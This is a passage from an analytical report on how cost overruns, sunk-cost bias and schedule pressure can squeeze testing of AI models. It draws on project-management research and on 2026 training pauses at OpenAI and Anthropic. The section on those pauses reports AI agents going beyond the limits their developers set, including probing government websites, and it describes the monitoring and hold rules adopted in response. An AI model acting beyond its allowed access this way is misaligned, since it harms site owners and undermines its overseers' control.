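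Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe promoters who leave safety and environmental costs out of the first estimate because a cheaper project is more likely to win approval, even though someone will have to pay those costs later. They mention a light-rail line in Los Angeles whose builders later added safer crossings and new fences at substantial cost. The equivalent in AI would be a plan that budgets for training and routine evaluation but not for the safeguards the model might turn out to need.

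### How to size a reserve

A single cost estimate, such as $100 million, doesn't show how likely the project is to exceed it. To size a reserve, the planner replaces that figure with a range of possible costs and the probability of each. The sponsor then decides what risk of an overrun it will accept. The reserve is the difference between the original estimate and the cost at that level of risk. The P80 is the cost that a project has an 80% chance of staying within, and the P50 is the cost it has an even chance of staying within.

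The hard part is estimating the probabilities. A project team can list the risks it sees and add up their effects, but it will probably miss some risks and underrate others. Reference class forecasting replaces the list with the record of similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) traces the theory to research on judgement that won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and describes the method's first practical use, in forecasting the costs of large transport projects.

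*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) uses a new underground railway to explain the method. The planners collect comparable past projects, work out how far each one's final cost exceeded its forecast, and use the spread of those errors to adjust their own forecast. If promoters estimate a rail project at £4 billion, the chance of finishing it within that budget is much less than 50%. Planners would have to add £1.6 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 50%, and £2.7 billion to cut it to 10%.

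Since 18% of IT projects overrun by more than half, a project would need a reserve of about 50% of its estimate to have an 82% chance of staying within budget. According to the 2022 study, the contingency in IT estimates was usually much smaller, at most 15%.

The right level of confidence also depends on how many projects the sponsor has. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that the owner of a large portfolio can budget for the mean, because savings on some projects pay for overruns on others. They usually recommend the P80 or higher for a sponsor with one large project, which cannot count on savings elsewhere. An AI company training one flagship model is closer to the second case, even if it also runs thousands of small experiments.

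Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to budget large programmes at a 70% joint confidence level, meaning an estimated 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the launch date. This is stricter than requiring a 70% chance of meeting each target separately. A programme with an 80% chance of meeting each target would have only a 64% chance of meeting both if the two were independent. Late projects also tend to be expensive, so the true figure is somewhere between 64% and 80%. A joint standard suits AI because a developer may run out of time while it still has plenty of money. However, the 70% estimate is only as reliable as the project's own list of risks, a weakness that reference class forecasting is meant to avoid.

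Flyvbjerg and colleagues count a dozen independent evaluations in which reference class forecasting was more accurate than other methods. In one, Batselier and Vanhoucke tested the method on real construction projects and found that it performed best for both cost and time. This is good evidence for ordinary projects, although several of the evaluations share an author, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues helped to develop the method.

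Edinburgh's tram system shows why it is hard to judge the method by a single case. Its planners began with a P80 forecast, which the final cost exceeded. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui treat this as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that one in five P80 forecasts should turn out too low, and that the planners had later gone back to conventional estimates. A fairer test would take many P80 forecasts and check whether about a fifth of the projects exceed them.

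A novel project may also have few good comparisons. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) calculates reserves from 25 completed road projects. With so few, the reserve needed to limit the risk of an overrun to 10% depends on the two or three worst cases. A developer planning its largest model yet has even fewer past runs of that size, and the chips and methods have changed since most of them. It could base a forecast on its own smaller programmes, or on other companies' programmes if they shared their records, but the forecast would have a wide margin of error.

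### How a reserve disappears

A reserve that looked large enough in the plan may be gone by the time testing starts. The first cut often comes at approval. A reserve has no named purpose, so an executive looking for savings may see it as padding, and the manager asking for money knows that a lower total is easier to approve. The planner Wachs interviewed faced this kind of pressure.

Early problems use up the next part of the reserve. If every team can draw on it, the teams that work first draw first, and each request may be reasonable. For example, the data team might need another week, and then the engineers might need replacement chips. At that point nobody knows what the evaluators will need, because they have no finished model to test.

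Whatever reserve is left may be in the wrong form. Spare money does not add days before a release date, and it may not buy more computing power if a developer's computing contracts are fixed and other customers have already taken the remaining chips.

A simple budget shows how these losses reach evaluation. Suppose a programme has 100 units of resources: 70 for the training run, 15 in reserve and 15 for evaluation. The units could be money, time or computing power. The total is fixed, evaluation comes last, and the run takes whatever it needs. Then

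loss to evaluation = (overrun × 70) − reserve

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 15. If the run overruns by 25%, it needs another 17.5 units. The reserve covers 15 of them, and evaluation loses the remaining 2.5, or 17% of its budget. Now suppose that an executive had trimmed the reserve to 5 units at approval, and the total to 90. The same overrun takes 12.5 units from evaluation, or 83%.

| Overrun on the run | Extra units needed | Lost to evaluation with a reserve of 15 | Lost to evaluation with a reserve of 5 |
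|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | None | 2 (13%) |
| 20% | 14 | None | 9 (60%) |
| 25% | 17.5 | 2.5 (17%) | 12.5 (83%) |
| 30% | 21 | 6 (40%) | All 15 |
| 50% | 35 | All 15 | All 15 |

At an overrun of 25%, evaluation lost one unit for each unit the executive had cut from the reserve. The executive may not have intended this, since the evaluation budget was still 15 units at approval.

After a 20% overrun, the evaluators still have their 15 units, but the larger reserve has only one unit left. If they find a dangerous ability and need to test the repairs, they will have almost nothing extra to draw on. Planners who assume the model will pass the first time therefore underestimate what evaluation will need.

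An overrun of more than 50% uses up the whole evaluation budget in both cases. If model programmes overran as often as the IT projects in Flyvbjerg's data, this would happen to 18% of them. That figure is an upper bound under harsh assumptions, since a developer can usually find more money, move the release date or abandon the model. The example applies best when the budget is measured in days and the company refuses to move the release date.

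### Data centres that cost more and open late

The 23 project types do not include data centres, so the evidence on the compute build-out comes from individual sites and commercial forecasts. The most striking cost increase is at a campus the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, where the company's estimate rose from $7 billion when it announced the project in 2025 to $16 billion when it secured financing in April 2026. The company did not respond to questions about the difference, according to *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026).

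The increase is 129%, which is slightly worse than the average nuclear plant's overrun if it counts as an overrun. But Love's objection about baselines applies, because the first number came from an announcement and the second from a financing deal, and neither is clearly the estimate on which someone decided to build. The campus may have grown, or the second figure may include equipment or interest that the first did not.

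Rising prices explain only part of the gap. The property firm JLL forecasts that building costs per megawatt will rise by 6% in 2026, which would add about $420 million to a $7 billion project. The average cost per square foot rose by 80% in a year, from $534 to $960, probably in part because more new buildings are for AI and need liquid cooling. Even an 80% increase would raise the cost of the campus to only $12.6 billion. Either the plan changed or the original figure was far too low, and the public record does not show which.

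Analysts disagree about delays. Early in 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate reported that up to half of the data-centre projects due worldwide that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported that up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction, although such sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

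SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing dataset, disputes this. Its article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) argues that Sightline counted speculative projects that nobody should have expected to open in 2026. Sightline had put the American capacity under construction at about 5 gigawatts, but SemiAnalysis's satellite images showed more than that at just two of the largest cloud companies. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for sites that others build and lease out.

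SemiAnalysis makes a good case against the headline number, but its forecast is stable because it allowed for the delays in advance. That stability doesn't show that builders are meeting their own targets. If a builder promises a site for June and an analyst forecasts December, a December opening matches the forecast but is still six months late for the company that planned to train a model there.

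Knuhtsen and colleagues describe several such cases. In one, the developer DataOne planned in March 2025 to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, and 100 megawatts by the end of the year. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months. The prefabricated shell went up very fast, but installing the cooling and electrical systems and making them work together took far longer, which shows a limit of modular construction. By mid-December about 25 megawatts were running, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 50 were complete in January or February 2026. Ten or eleven months is still fast for the industry, so the schedule was a bigger problem than the construction work.

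Experienced companies miss dates too. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus in New Mexico would be ready in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that has not cleared federal review. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that Oracle had already moved several sites for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, and that 526 of the 583 data-centre projects announced worldwide in 2025 had not reached construction by June 2026. The number of projects not yet under construction is weak evidence of delay, because permits, power and construction typically take two to three years.

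A late data centre can delay a model programme even if the researchers estimated their own work perfectly, because the developer has to start the run late or train on fewer chips for longer.

### Chips that fail during a run

Hardware failures during training are easier to plan for. The best public record, though old, is Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of pretraining the largest model on 16,384 chips. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted most jobs automatically from checkpoints. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

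Many small failures add up to a fairly predictable loss, much like broken panels on a solar farm. A developer that has seen 419 interruptions in 54 days can estimate quite well how many to expect in the next 54 and add a suitable margin to the schedule.

But the margin has to grow with the cluster. At Meta's failure rate, each chip would interrupt the run only about once in six years, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. If each restart took ten minutes, Meta's cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one about a third. Developers therefore have to make chips more reliable or restarts faster as they scale up. A developer that relied on its experience with smaller clusters would set aside too little time.

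Flaws in the data or the training method are harder to budget for, because a run may have only one, and it can waste anything from an afternoon of training to the whole run. These failures are the most likely to cause extreme overruns like those seen in IT projects. There is little public information about them. Even for well-known disappointments such as GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the companies never published the original budget or schedule, so outsiders can't calculate an overrun.

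### What developers disclose about reserves

No leading AI developer publishes how much time, money or computing power it reserves for evaluation, or whether it reserves any. The filings of MiniMax and Z.ai show what the companies spent on research computing, but not what they had planned to spend on a particular model. So while there is good evidence from other industries that estimates are too low and reserves too small, and some from data centres, there is almost none from model programmes.

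A developer with no formal reserve could still lend its evaluators chips from other work, as Anthropic could from its single pool of computing power, but it could not give them more time.

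## Whether projects continue because of money already spent

When a model programme has exceeded its estimate and used up its reserve, the developer can still protect testing by pausing the programme for a few weeks or ending it. The third link in the proposed chain is that the money already spent makes managers unwilling to stop. Psychologists have studied this reluctance since the 1970s, mostly in experiments. In 2026 AI developers paused, delayed or dropped several models, and those decisions show how far this reluctance affects them.

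### When finishing is the right choice

A company should finish a project if

expected value of the finished result > remaining cost

The remaining cost includes whatever the staff and chips could earn on other work. Sunk costs appear on neither side.

Suppose a developer has spent $400 million on a model and needs another $100 million to finish it. A rival has released something similar, so the developer now expects its own model to earn only $150 million. That return wouldn't justify starting a $500 million project, but most of the money is already spent. Finishing would reduce the developer's loss from $400 million to $350 million, so it should finish even though the project has been a failure.

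Then evaluators estimate a 0.8% chance that the model will cause a $10 billion accident, an expected harm of $80 million. The finished model is now worth $70 million, less than it would cost to complete, so the developer should stop. A manager who objects that stopping would waste $400 million is committing the sunk-cost fallacy, since finishing would not bring that money back.

The developer may also be able to make the model safer. If spending another $20 million on safeguards cuts the chance of an accident to 0.2%, the expected harm falls to $20 million and finishing is worthwhile again.

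| Choice | Further cost | Earnings | Expected harm | Net value from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Finish at once | $100 million | $150 million | $80 million | −$30 million |
| Add safeguards, then finish | $120 million | $150 million | $20 million | +$10 million |

The table includes the full cost of an accident, but a company may consider only the part it expects to pay. If that part is a tenth, finishing at once is worth $42 million to the company and adding safeguards is worth $28 million, so it skips the safeguards. It would make the same choice if it had not already spent $400 million, though an outsider might blame that spending.

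The timing of evaluations matters even for a company that isn't biased by money already spent. Suppose a model will cost $500 million and earn $600 million. A developer that knew at the start to expect $150 million of harm would not begin, because the harm exceeds the $100 million profit. If evaluators find the same harm when $100 million remains to be spent, finishing still leaves the developer $350 million better off than stopping. Evaluation at the end of a programme therefore reveals dangers when the case for going ahead is strongest, which is a reason to test checkpoints along the way.

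The rule also depends on a good estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose managers believe that a model worth $150 million needs another $100 million, spend it, and then find that they need $100 million more. Each time, they expect a net gain of $50 million from finishing. After five rounds they have spent $500 million without letting past spending influence them. From outside, this is hard to distinguish from escalation of commitment. Since cost estimates for large projects are so often too low, repeated underestimation is probably a common reason why bad projects continue.

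### What the experiments found

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, ran the best-known early experiment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played the financial vice-president of a company in decline. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while the others read that a predecessor had chosen. All then learned whether the funded division had done well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much the students gave, on average, to the division that had received the original $10 million.

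| Who made the first choice | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| A predecessor | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Only the students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division clearly more than half. Any greater need for money in a struggling division would have applied equally to the students who inherited the choice, yet they gave it $3.64 million less. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, the wish to prove an earlier decision right. Because every student saw the same past spending, his experiment tested the effect of responsibility, not the effect of the amount spent.

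In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer more directly tested the effect of money already spent. In one experiment, a university theatre randomly assigned 60 season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. People who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 in both discount groups. They all held the same tickets, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

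In another experiment, closer to a technology project, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, although a competitor had begun selling a better one. If the company had already spent 90% of the plane's $10 million budget, 41 of 48 people (85%) chose to spend the last $1 million finishing it. If an employee suggested starting the plane with the last $1 million of the research budget, only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed. The remaining cost and the result were the same in both versions, so under the rule the decision should be the same.

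The first version also described the project as 90% complete, so people may have continued because they wanted to finish what they had started, not because of the $9 million. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated the two explanations in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (1993). They varied the share of the budget spent independently of the share of the work done, and found that progress strongly affected people's willingness to continue, while past spending had little effect. Part of the effect of progress is rational, because a nearly finished project usually needs less money to complete. The rest is a preference for finishing things, which could affect an AI developer as much as a dislike of waste.

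Later reviews support a sunk-cost effect on average. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of research on escalation and found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility made people more likely to continue. *On the Sunk-Cost Effect in Economic Decision-Making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2015) also found an overall effect when it combined studies of unfinished projects with studies of things people had already paid for. Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if journals favour positive results, so a large replication is a useful check. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people how likely they would be to attend a football game on a freezing day. People who imagined paying for the ticket said they were more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free. The difference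 was about 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the paying group would give a higher answer than one from the other group about 58% of the time. The bias is real but too small to predict what any one company will do.

People with relevant expertise sometimes become less willing to continue a project as spending on it grows. In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked petroleum geologists to make decisions about drilling. The more dry wells the company had drilled, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another. Each dry well cost money but was also evidence that the site had no oil, and the geologists acted on that evidence. An AI researcher who sees a training run fall short of its forecast may likewise become less willing to continue it.

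In *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, Northcraft and Neale (1986) found that people were less likely to persist with a failing project when the experimenters spelled out what else the money could buy. AI developers rarely need that reminder, because research teams and customers compete for the same chips every day.

Evidence from real companies is scarcer, but some of it supports Staw's point about responsibility. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. This does not prove that the old managers were escalating, because new managers also benefit from declaring losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors. But it suggests that a new decision-maker makes stopping easier. Some governments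 rely on a similar idea in laws that require reviews of failing weapons programmes.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Megaprojects, unlike experiments that last minutes, run long enough for a company's finances and reputation to become tied to them. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993), Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied one of the most expensive examples, the Shoreham nuclear plant. The Long Island Lighting Company, a utility near New York City, announced the plant in 1966 at an expected cost of about $75 million. By the time the company gave up in 1989, it had spent more than $5 billion, and the plant had never sold electricity commercially.

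Ross and Staw concluded that the reasons for continuing changed over time. At first the economic case was good, because demand for electricity was growing quickly and nuclear power looked cheap. As costs rose and demand slowed, managers who had publicly defended the project had more to lose by admitting a mistake. Later the plant became such a large part of the company's finances that abandoning it could have bankrupted the company. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 brought stricter rules on emergency planning, and local and state officials refused to support an evacuation plan for Long Island. The company still finished the reactor and tested it at low power.

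The company stopped when New York State offered a settlement that made stopping much cheaper. The state took over the plant for a nominal price and closed it, and the company could recover much of its money by charging customers more. Ross and Staw's account suggests that the consequences of stopping can keep a company in a project even after its managers have lost faith in it.

Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because it was extreme, so the case shows how escalation can develop but not how often it does. Some of the persistence may also have been rational. When a reactor is nearly complete and its owner expects permission to run it, the remaining cost can be small compared with the revenue from years of electricity sales. The utility's mistake may have been expecting to get that permission.

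Among AI projects, the compute build-out is most like Shoreham, because a company with long leases and large debts may not survive without the income it expected. A single model could become as hard to drop if the company depended on it to pay for its data centres, because dropping it would then put the whole company at risk.

### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Two models from 2025 are the best-known large disappointments in AI. OpenAI persisted with one of them, GPT-4.5, even though development was slow and costly. The Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024) reported that the project, then code-named Orion, had lasted more than 18 months and involved at least two large training runs. It also reported that a six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone.

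OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Lockwood, it cost 15 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as GPT-4o, the company's mainstream model. Two months later OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower price. It withdrew the model in July.

OpenAI may have spent so long developing GPT-4.5 because of the money it had already put in, but it also had good reasons to persist. GPT-4 had shown that much larger models could be much better, and OpenAI could not be sure this pattern had weakened without trying. The withdrawal is clearer evidence against escalation, because a company trying to justify its past spending would have kept selling the model, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within two months of release. But serving GPT-4.5 used scarce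 chips, so dropping it saved money at once. Dropping a model before release is harder, because managers can still hope that a little more training will rescue it.

Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which it announced in April 2025 while still training it. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release until autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished the training but held the model back because of poor results, and that the leaders of its new AI laboratory were discussing whether to abandon it.

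Those leaders had only recently taken charge. Staw's experiment and the bank data suggest that newcomers find it easier to give up a failing project, so the change of leadership may have helped Meta give up Behemoth. Meta also kept some of the benefit of Behemoth, because it had used the model to help train a smaller one, Maverick. Both companies gave up on very expensive models. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did so as early as the rule would recommend, because they don't have figures for what each company still had to spend and expected to gain.

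### Why companies kept building giant clusters

The machines built for such models may be harder to give up than the models. Lockwood argues that the failure of GPT-4.5 showed that developers did not need ultra-large training clusters. He notes that OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed people much more, and he infers that the company trained it on a smaller, older machine. Yet in autumn 2025 Microsoft and Amazon both unveiled larger clusters than before, including Amazon's Rainier, which has nearly half a million of the company's own Trainium2 chips. Lockwood attributes the continued building mostly to sunk cost.

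Lockwood's evidence is the timing of Microsoft's Wisconsin site. Microsoft chose the site soon after GPT-4 had made bigger models look like the way forward. By the time it was nearly complete, researchers had found other ways to improve models. In his view, the new machines "were designed to solve a problem that no longer exists."

This explains why the clusters were larger than developers needed, but it does not show that finishing them was a mistake. Lockwood accepts that the machines remain useful for training. A company with a half-built data centre has to compare the remaining cost with what the finished site could earn, and developers have been willing to pay billions of dollars a quarter for computing power. Developers can also use a giant cluster for many smaller jobs. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore have finished their sites even if they ignored what they had already spent.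 Escalation would be a better explanation if companies approved another generation of single, enormous training clusters after learning that they did not need them. Lockwood doubts that they will be able to justify this.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. From August onwards, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted important work after several cases of AI agents going beyond the limits their developers set, and signs that new models were becoming more dangerous.

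| Announced | Decision | Length | Money already spent on that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | No end date given | Unknown |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses an RL pause for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Probably large, since RL follows pretraining |
| 18 August | OpenAI keeps its largest planned RL run on hold | No end date given | Probably little on the run itself |
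| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Unknown |
| Late September | OpenAI refuses to resume training one model | Permanent | Unknown |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | Probably most of the cost |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses that it has postponed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks | Probably little |
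| 30 November | Anthropic discloses that it has held back some launches | Until its filters against misuse improve | Probably most of the cost |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses that it has limited internal use of a model | While testing and stronger controls continue | Probably most of the cost |

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, though some news reports, including one from ABC News, described it as upcoming. A significant number of jobs involving Astra were also waiting for more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

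The two-week pause is reasonable evidence against a strong sunk-cost bias, because OpenAI had probably paid for most of the pretraining by then. The hold on the largest run is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had spent little on a run it had not started. The hold may have set back progress more than the pause did, though, since OpenAI gave no date for starting the run. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones.

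In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an incident on the 20th, then extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI gave the 20 September incident as the reason for the wider pause in a report quoted by Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Readers could easily mistake separate incidents on government websites for the cause, because OpenAI disclosed them hours before it announced the wider pause, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the 20 September incident, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The wider pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI ordered it later.

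OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model involved. It could have argued that the model was already learning to behave better, because the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. A strong sunk-cost bias should prevent a company from permanently giving up a partly trained model. But OpenAI did not say how much it had spent on the model. It may have lost little if the model was a small research project or if the company could go back to an earlier checkpoint.

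GPT-6.1 Astra was much closer to customers when OpenAI shelved it. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so the company had probably paid for nearly all of the training. Under the rule, finishing looks most attractive at this point, because the remaining cost is small and the sales are close. The decision is therefore the strongest case against escalation in 2026. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). The company gave up one version but continued the programme, and it may have reused much of the work.

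### What Anthropic delayed

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November applied to pretraining of its next model, which did not yet exist. The company postponed pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Press accounts combined this decision with others about different models at different stages. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opens by describing a six-week delay to the public release and internal use of the company's latest model.

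Anthropic postponed the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough. It also limited how its own staff could use a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei, quoted by Johnson, called these "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment".

The held launches are the better test of sunk-cost bias, because Anthropic had finished or nearly finished those models and could have earned money from them. Amodei did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot estimate the lost revenue. The company had spent little on the postponed pretraining run, but it had presumably planned to use chips and staff for it in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei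 calling six weeks "very substantial in a race" where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. A delay fixed in advance makes escalation less likely, because managers do not have to decide whether to stop at the point when they are most eager to continue. OpenAI adopted a similar default for its monitoring in August. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

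### What the stops cost, and why companies made them

OpenAI said that tightening the security of its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Neither company quantified these losses.

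A rough calculation suggests that the cost of idle chips during the pause was modest. Leaving the $4 billion cluster from the earlier example idle for two weeks would cost about $38 million, less than 4% of a billion-dollar model programme. The actual cost may have been lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. Even a company with a moderate sunk-cost bias might accept a pause at that price, especially if it expected to resume.

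Some observers doubted that safety was the real reason for the August pause. Liu reports that some Chinese and other internet users saw it as fashionable marketing, and one wondered whether laboratories would start using safety to explain disappointing training runs. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety is the real reason, because they see neither the results of the runs nor the evidence that the new safeguards work. OpenAI was also under financial pressure. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion between the first and second quarters, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed.

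That pressure could explain a misleading excuse for weak results, but it was also a reason to release new products quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing stock-market listings in August, which also gave them reasons for both caution and speed. A reputation for caution might reassure investors, but delaying a model could reduce the revenue those investors were paying for. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its August measures were simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident and described them as part of a wider tightening of standards. But given the timing, public incidents probably contributed, and a developer may be less willing to stop when nobody outside knows about a problem.

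A company's motive for dropping a model matters less for the question of sunk costs than for whether the company can be trusted. If OpenAI had dropped a weak model and claimed the reason was safety, it would still have dropped the model despite the money already spent. The motive matters more for predicting the next decision. A company that stops because it fears an accident should stop again when it finds a similar danger, but one that stops to protect its reputation may continue if it can keep the danger private.

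A pause also affects evaluation directly, because evaluators need to run the models the company has stopped using. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training. In August, when many Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, the company said it was moving safety and alignment work first, so its safety researchers did not have to wait behind teams working on capabilities.

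## How late projects cut testing in defence, space and infrastructure

A late project that keeps its finish date has to make up the time in the remaining work, which for weapons, spacecraft and railways is often testing. Auditors and accident investigators have recorded in detail how several large projects cut testing this way, and their accounts are the best evidence for the last link in the proposed chain.

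### Why testing absorbs the delay

Testing comes near the end of a project, when earlier problems may have used up the reserve. Cuts to testing are also harder to see than cuts to construction. A missing station is obvious, but a railway looks the same if its builders skip a month of signal tests. When a test finds nothing, managers may wonder why they paid for it, even though they have learned that one possible fault is probably absent.

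A project's end date is often public, as Crossrail's was, so managers who move it face criticism at once. If they cut a test instead, they face criticism only if something goes wrong, perhaps after they have left.

A modest delay in building can take a large share of the testing. If the finish date is fixed, then

share of testing lost = building delay × (planned building time ÷ planned testing time)

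Suppose a project with a fixed deadline plans nine months of building and three of testing. If building takes 20% longer than planned, it uses up 1.8 months of the testing period, or 60%. If building takes a third longer, no time is left for testing.

The number of faults that get through depends on how quickly testers find them. Suppose the system has 100 faults when testing begins, and testers find half of the remaining faults each month.

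| Building delay | Testing time left | Faults still undiscovered at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 13 |
| 10% | 2.1 months | 23 |
| 20% | 1.2 months | 44 |
| 30% | 0.3 months | 81 |
| 33% | None | 100 |

With a 20% delay, the system goes into service with about three and a half times as many faults as planned. Real testing doesn't follow such a smooth curve. Losing the last few weeks does less harm than the table suggests if testers run the most important tests first, and more if they leave the hardest tests until the end.

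The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many American weapons programmes tested late or incompletely. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a failed test could make a weapon look less attractive and expose it to budget cuts. Managers therefore had reason to postpone difficult tests and to avoid discussing the results openly.

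### Errors that surface late

Managers may not know how late a project is until testing begins. Kenneth Cooper, a management consultant, explained why in 1980, using a computer model he had helped build for a dispute between a shipbuilder and the US Navy. In what he called the rework cycle, crews complete tasks and managers count them all as done, although some contain errors. The errors stay hidden until later work or a test exposes them. Crews then redo the faulty tasks and make new errors in some of them.

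If crews get a share q of tasks right on each attempt, a task takes 1 ÷ q attempts on average. At 80% that is 1.25 attempts, and at 70% it is 1.43, which is 14% more work. Tired and hurried people make more mistakes, so trying to catch up can add to the remaining work.

Hidden errors can also use up testing time on a project that seems to be on schedule. Suppose the nine months of building consist of 100 equal tasks, and crews finish them all on time but get 20 wrong. Progress reports show the building work as complete, and testers find the errors only during the three months set aside for testing. Redoing the 20 tasks at the same pace takes 1.8 months, as long as the 20% delay in the earlier example. Testers then have to check the repairs as well.

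David Ford and John Sterman, who study projects with computer simulations, described the typical late project in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (2003). It appears to be about 90% complete by its original finish date, then stalls and takes about twice as long as planned. Their paper *The Liar's Club* (2003) reports that teams often know about errors and hide them. The title is one company's name for its weekly meetings of team leaders, where each leader kept quiet about delays in the hope that someone else would have to confess first and the deadline would move for everybody.

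Keeping quiet about a delay can be sensible for each team. Suppose five teams each have an 80% chance of being on time, independently of the others. If one team knows it is late, there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four is late too. If it waits, another team may take the blame. Meanwhile, other teams build on its faulty work, so the repairs are larger.

Overlapping the stages of a project makes late discoveries more expensive. Defence officials call it concurrency when production starts before testing ends. This saves time if the design is sound. But suppose a factory makes four aircraft a month and testers find a flaw 20 months after production began. If the repair costs $5 million per aircraft, fixing the 80 already built costs $400 million. Finding the flaw before production would have avoided nearly all of that cost.

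### The V-22 Osprey

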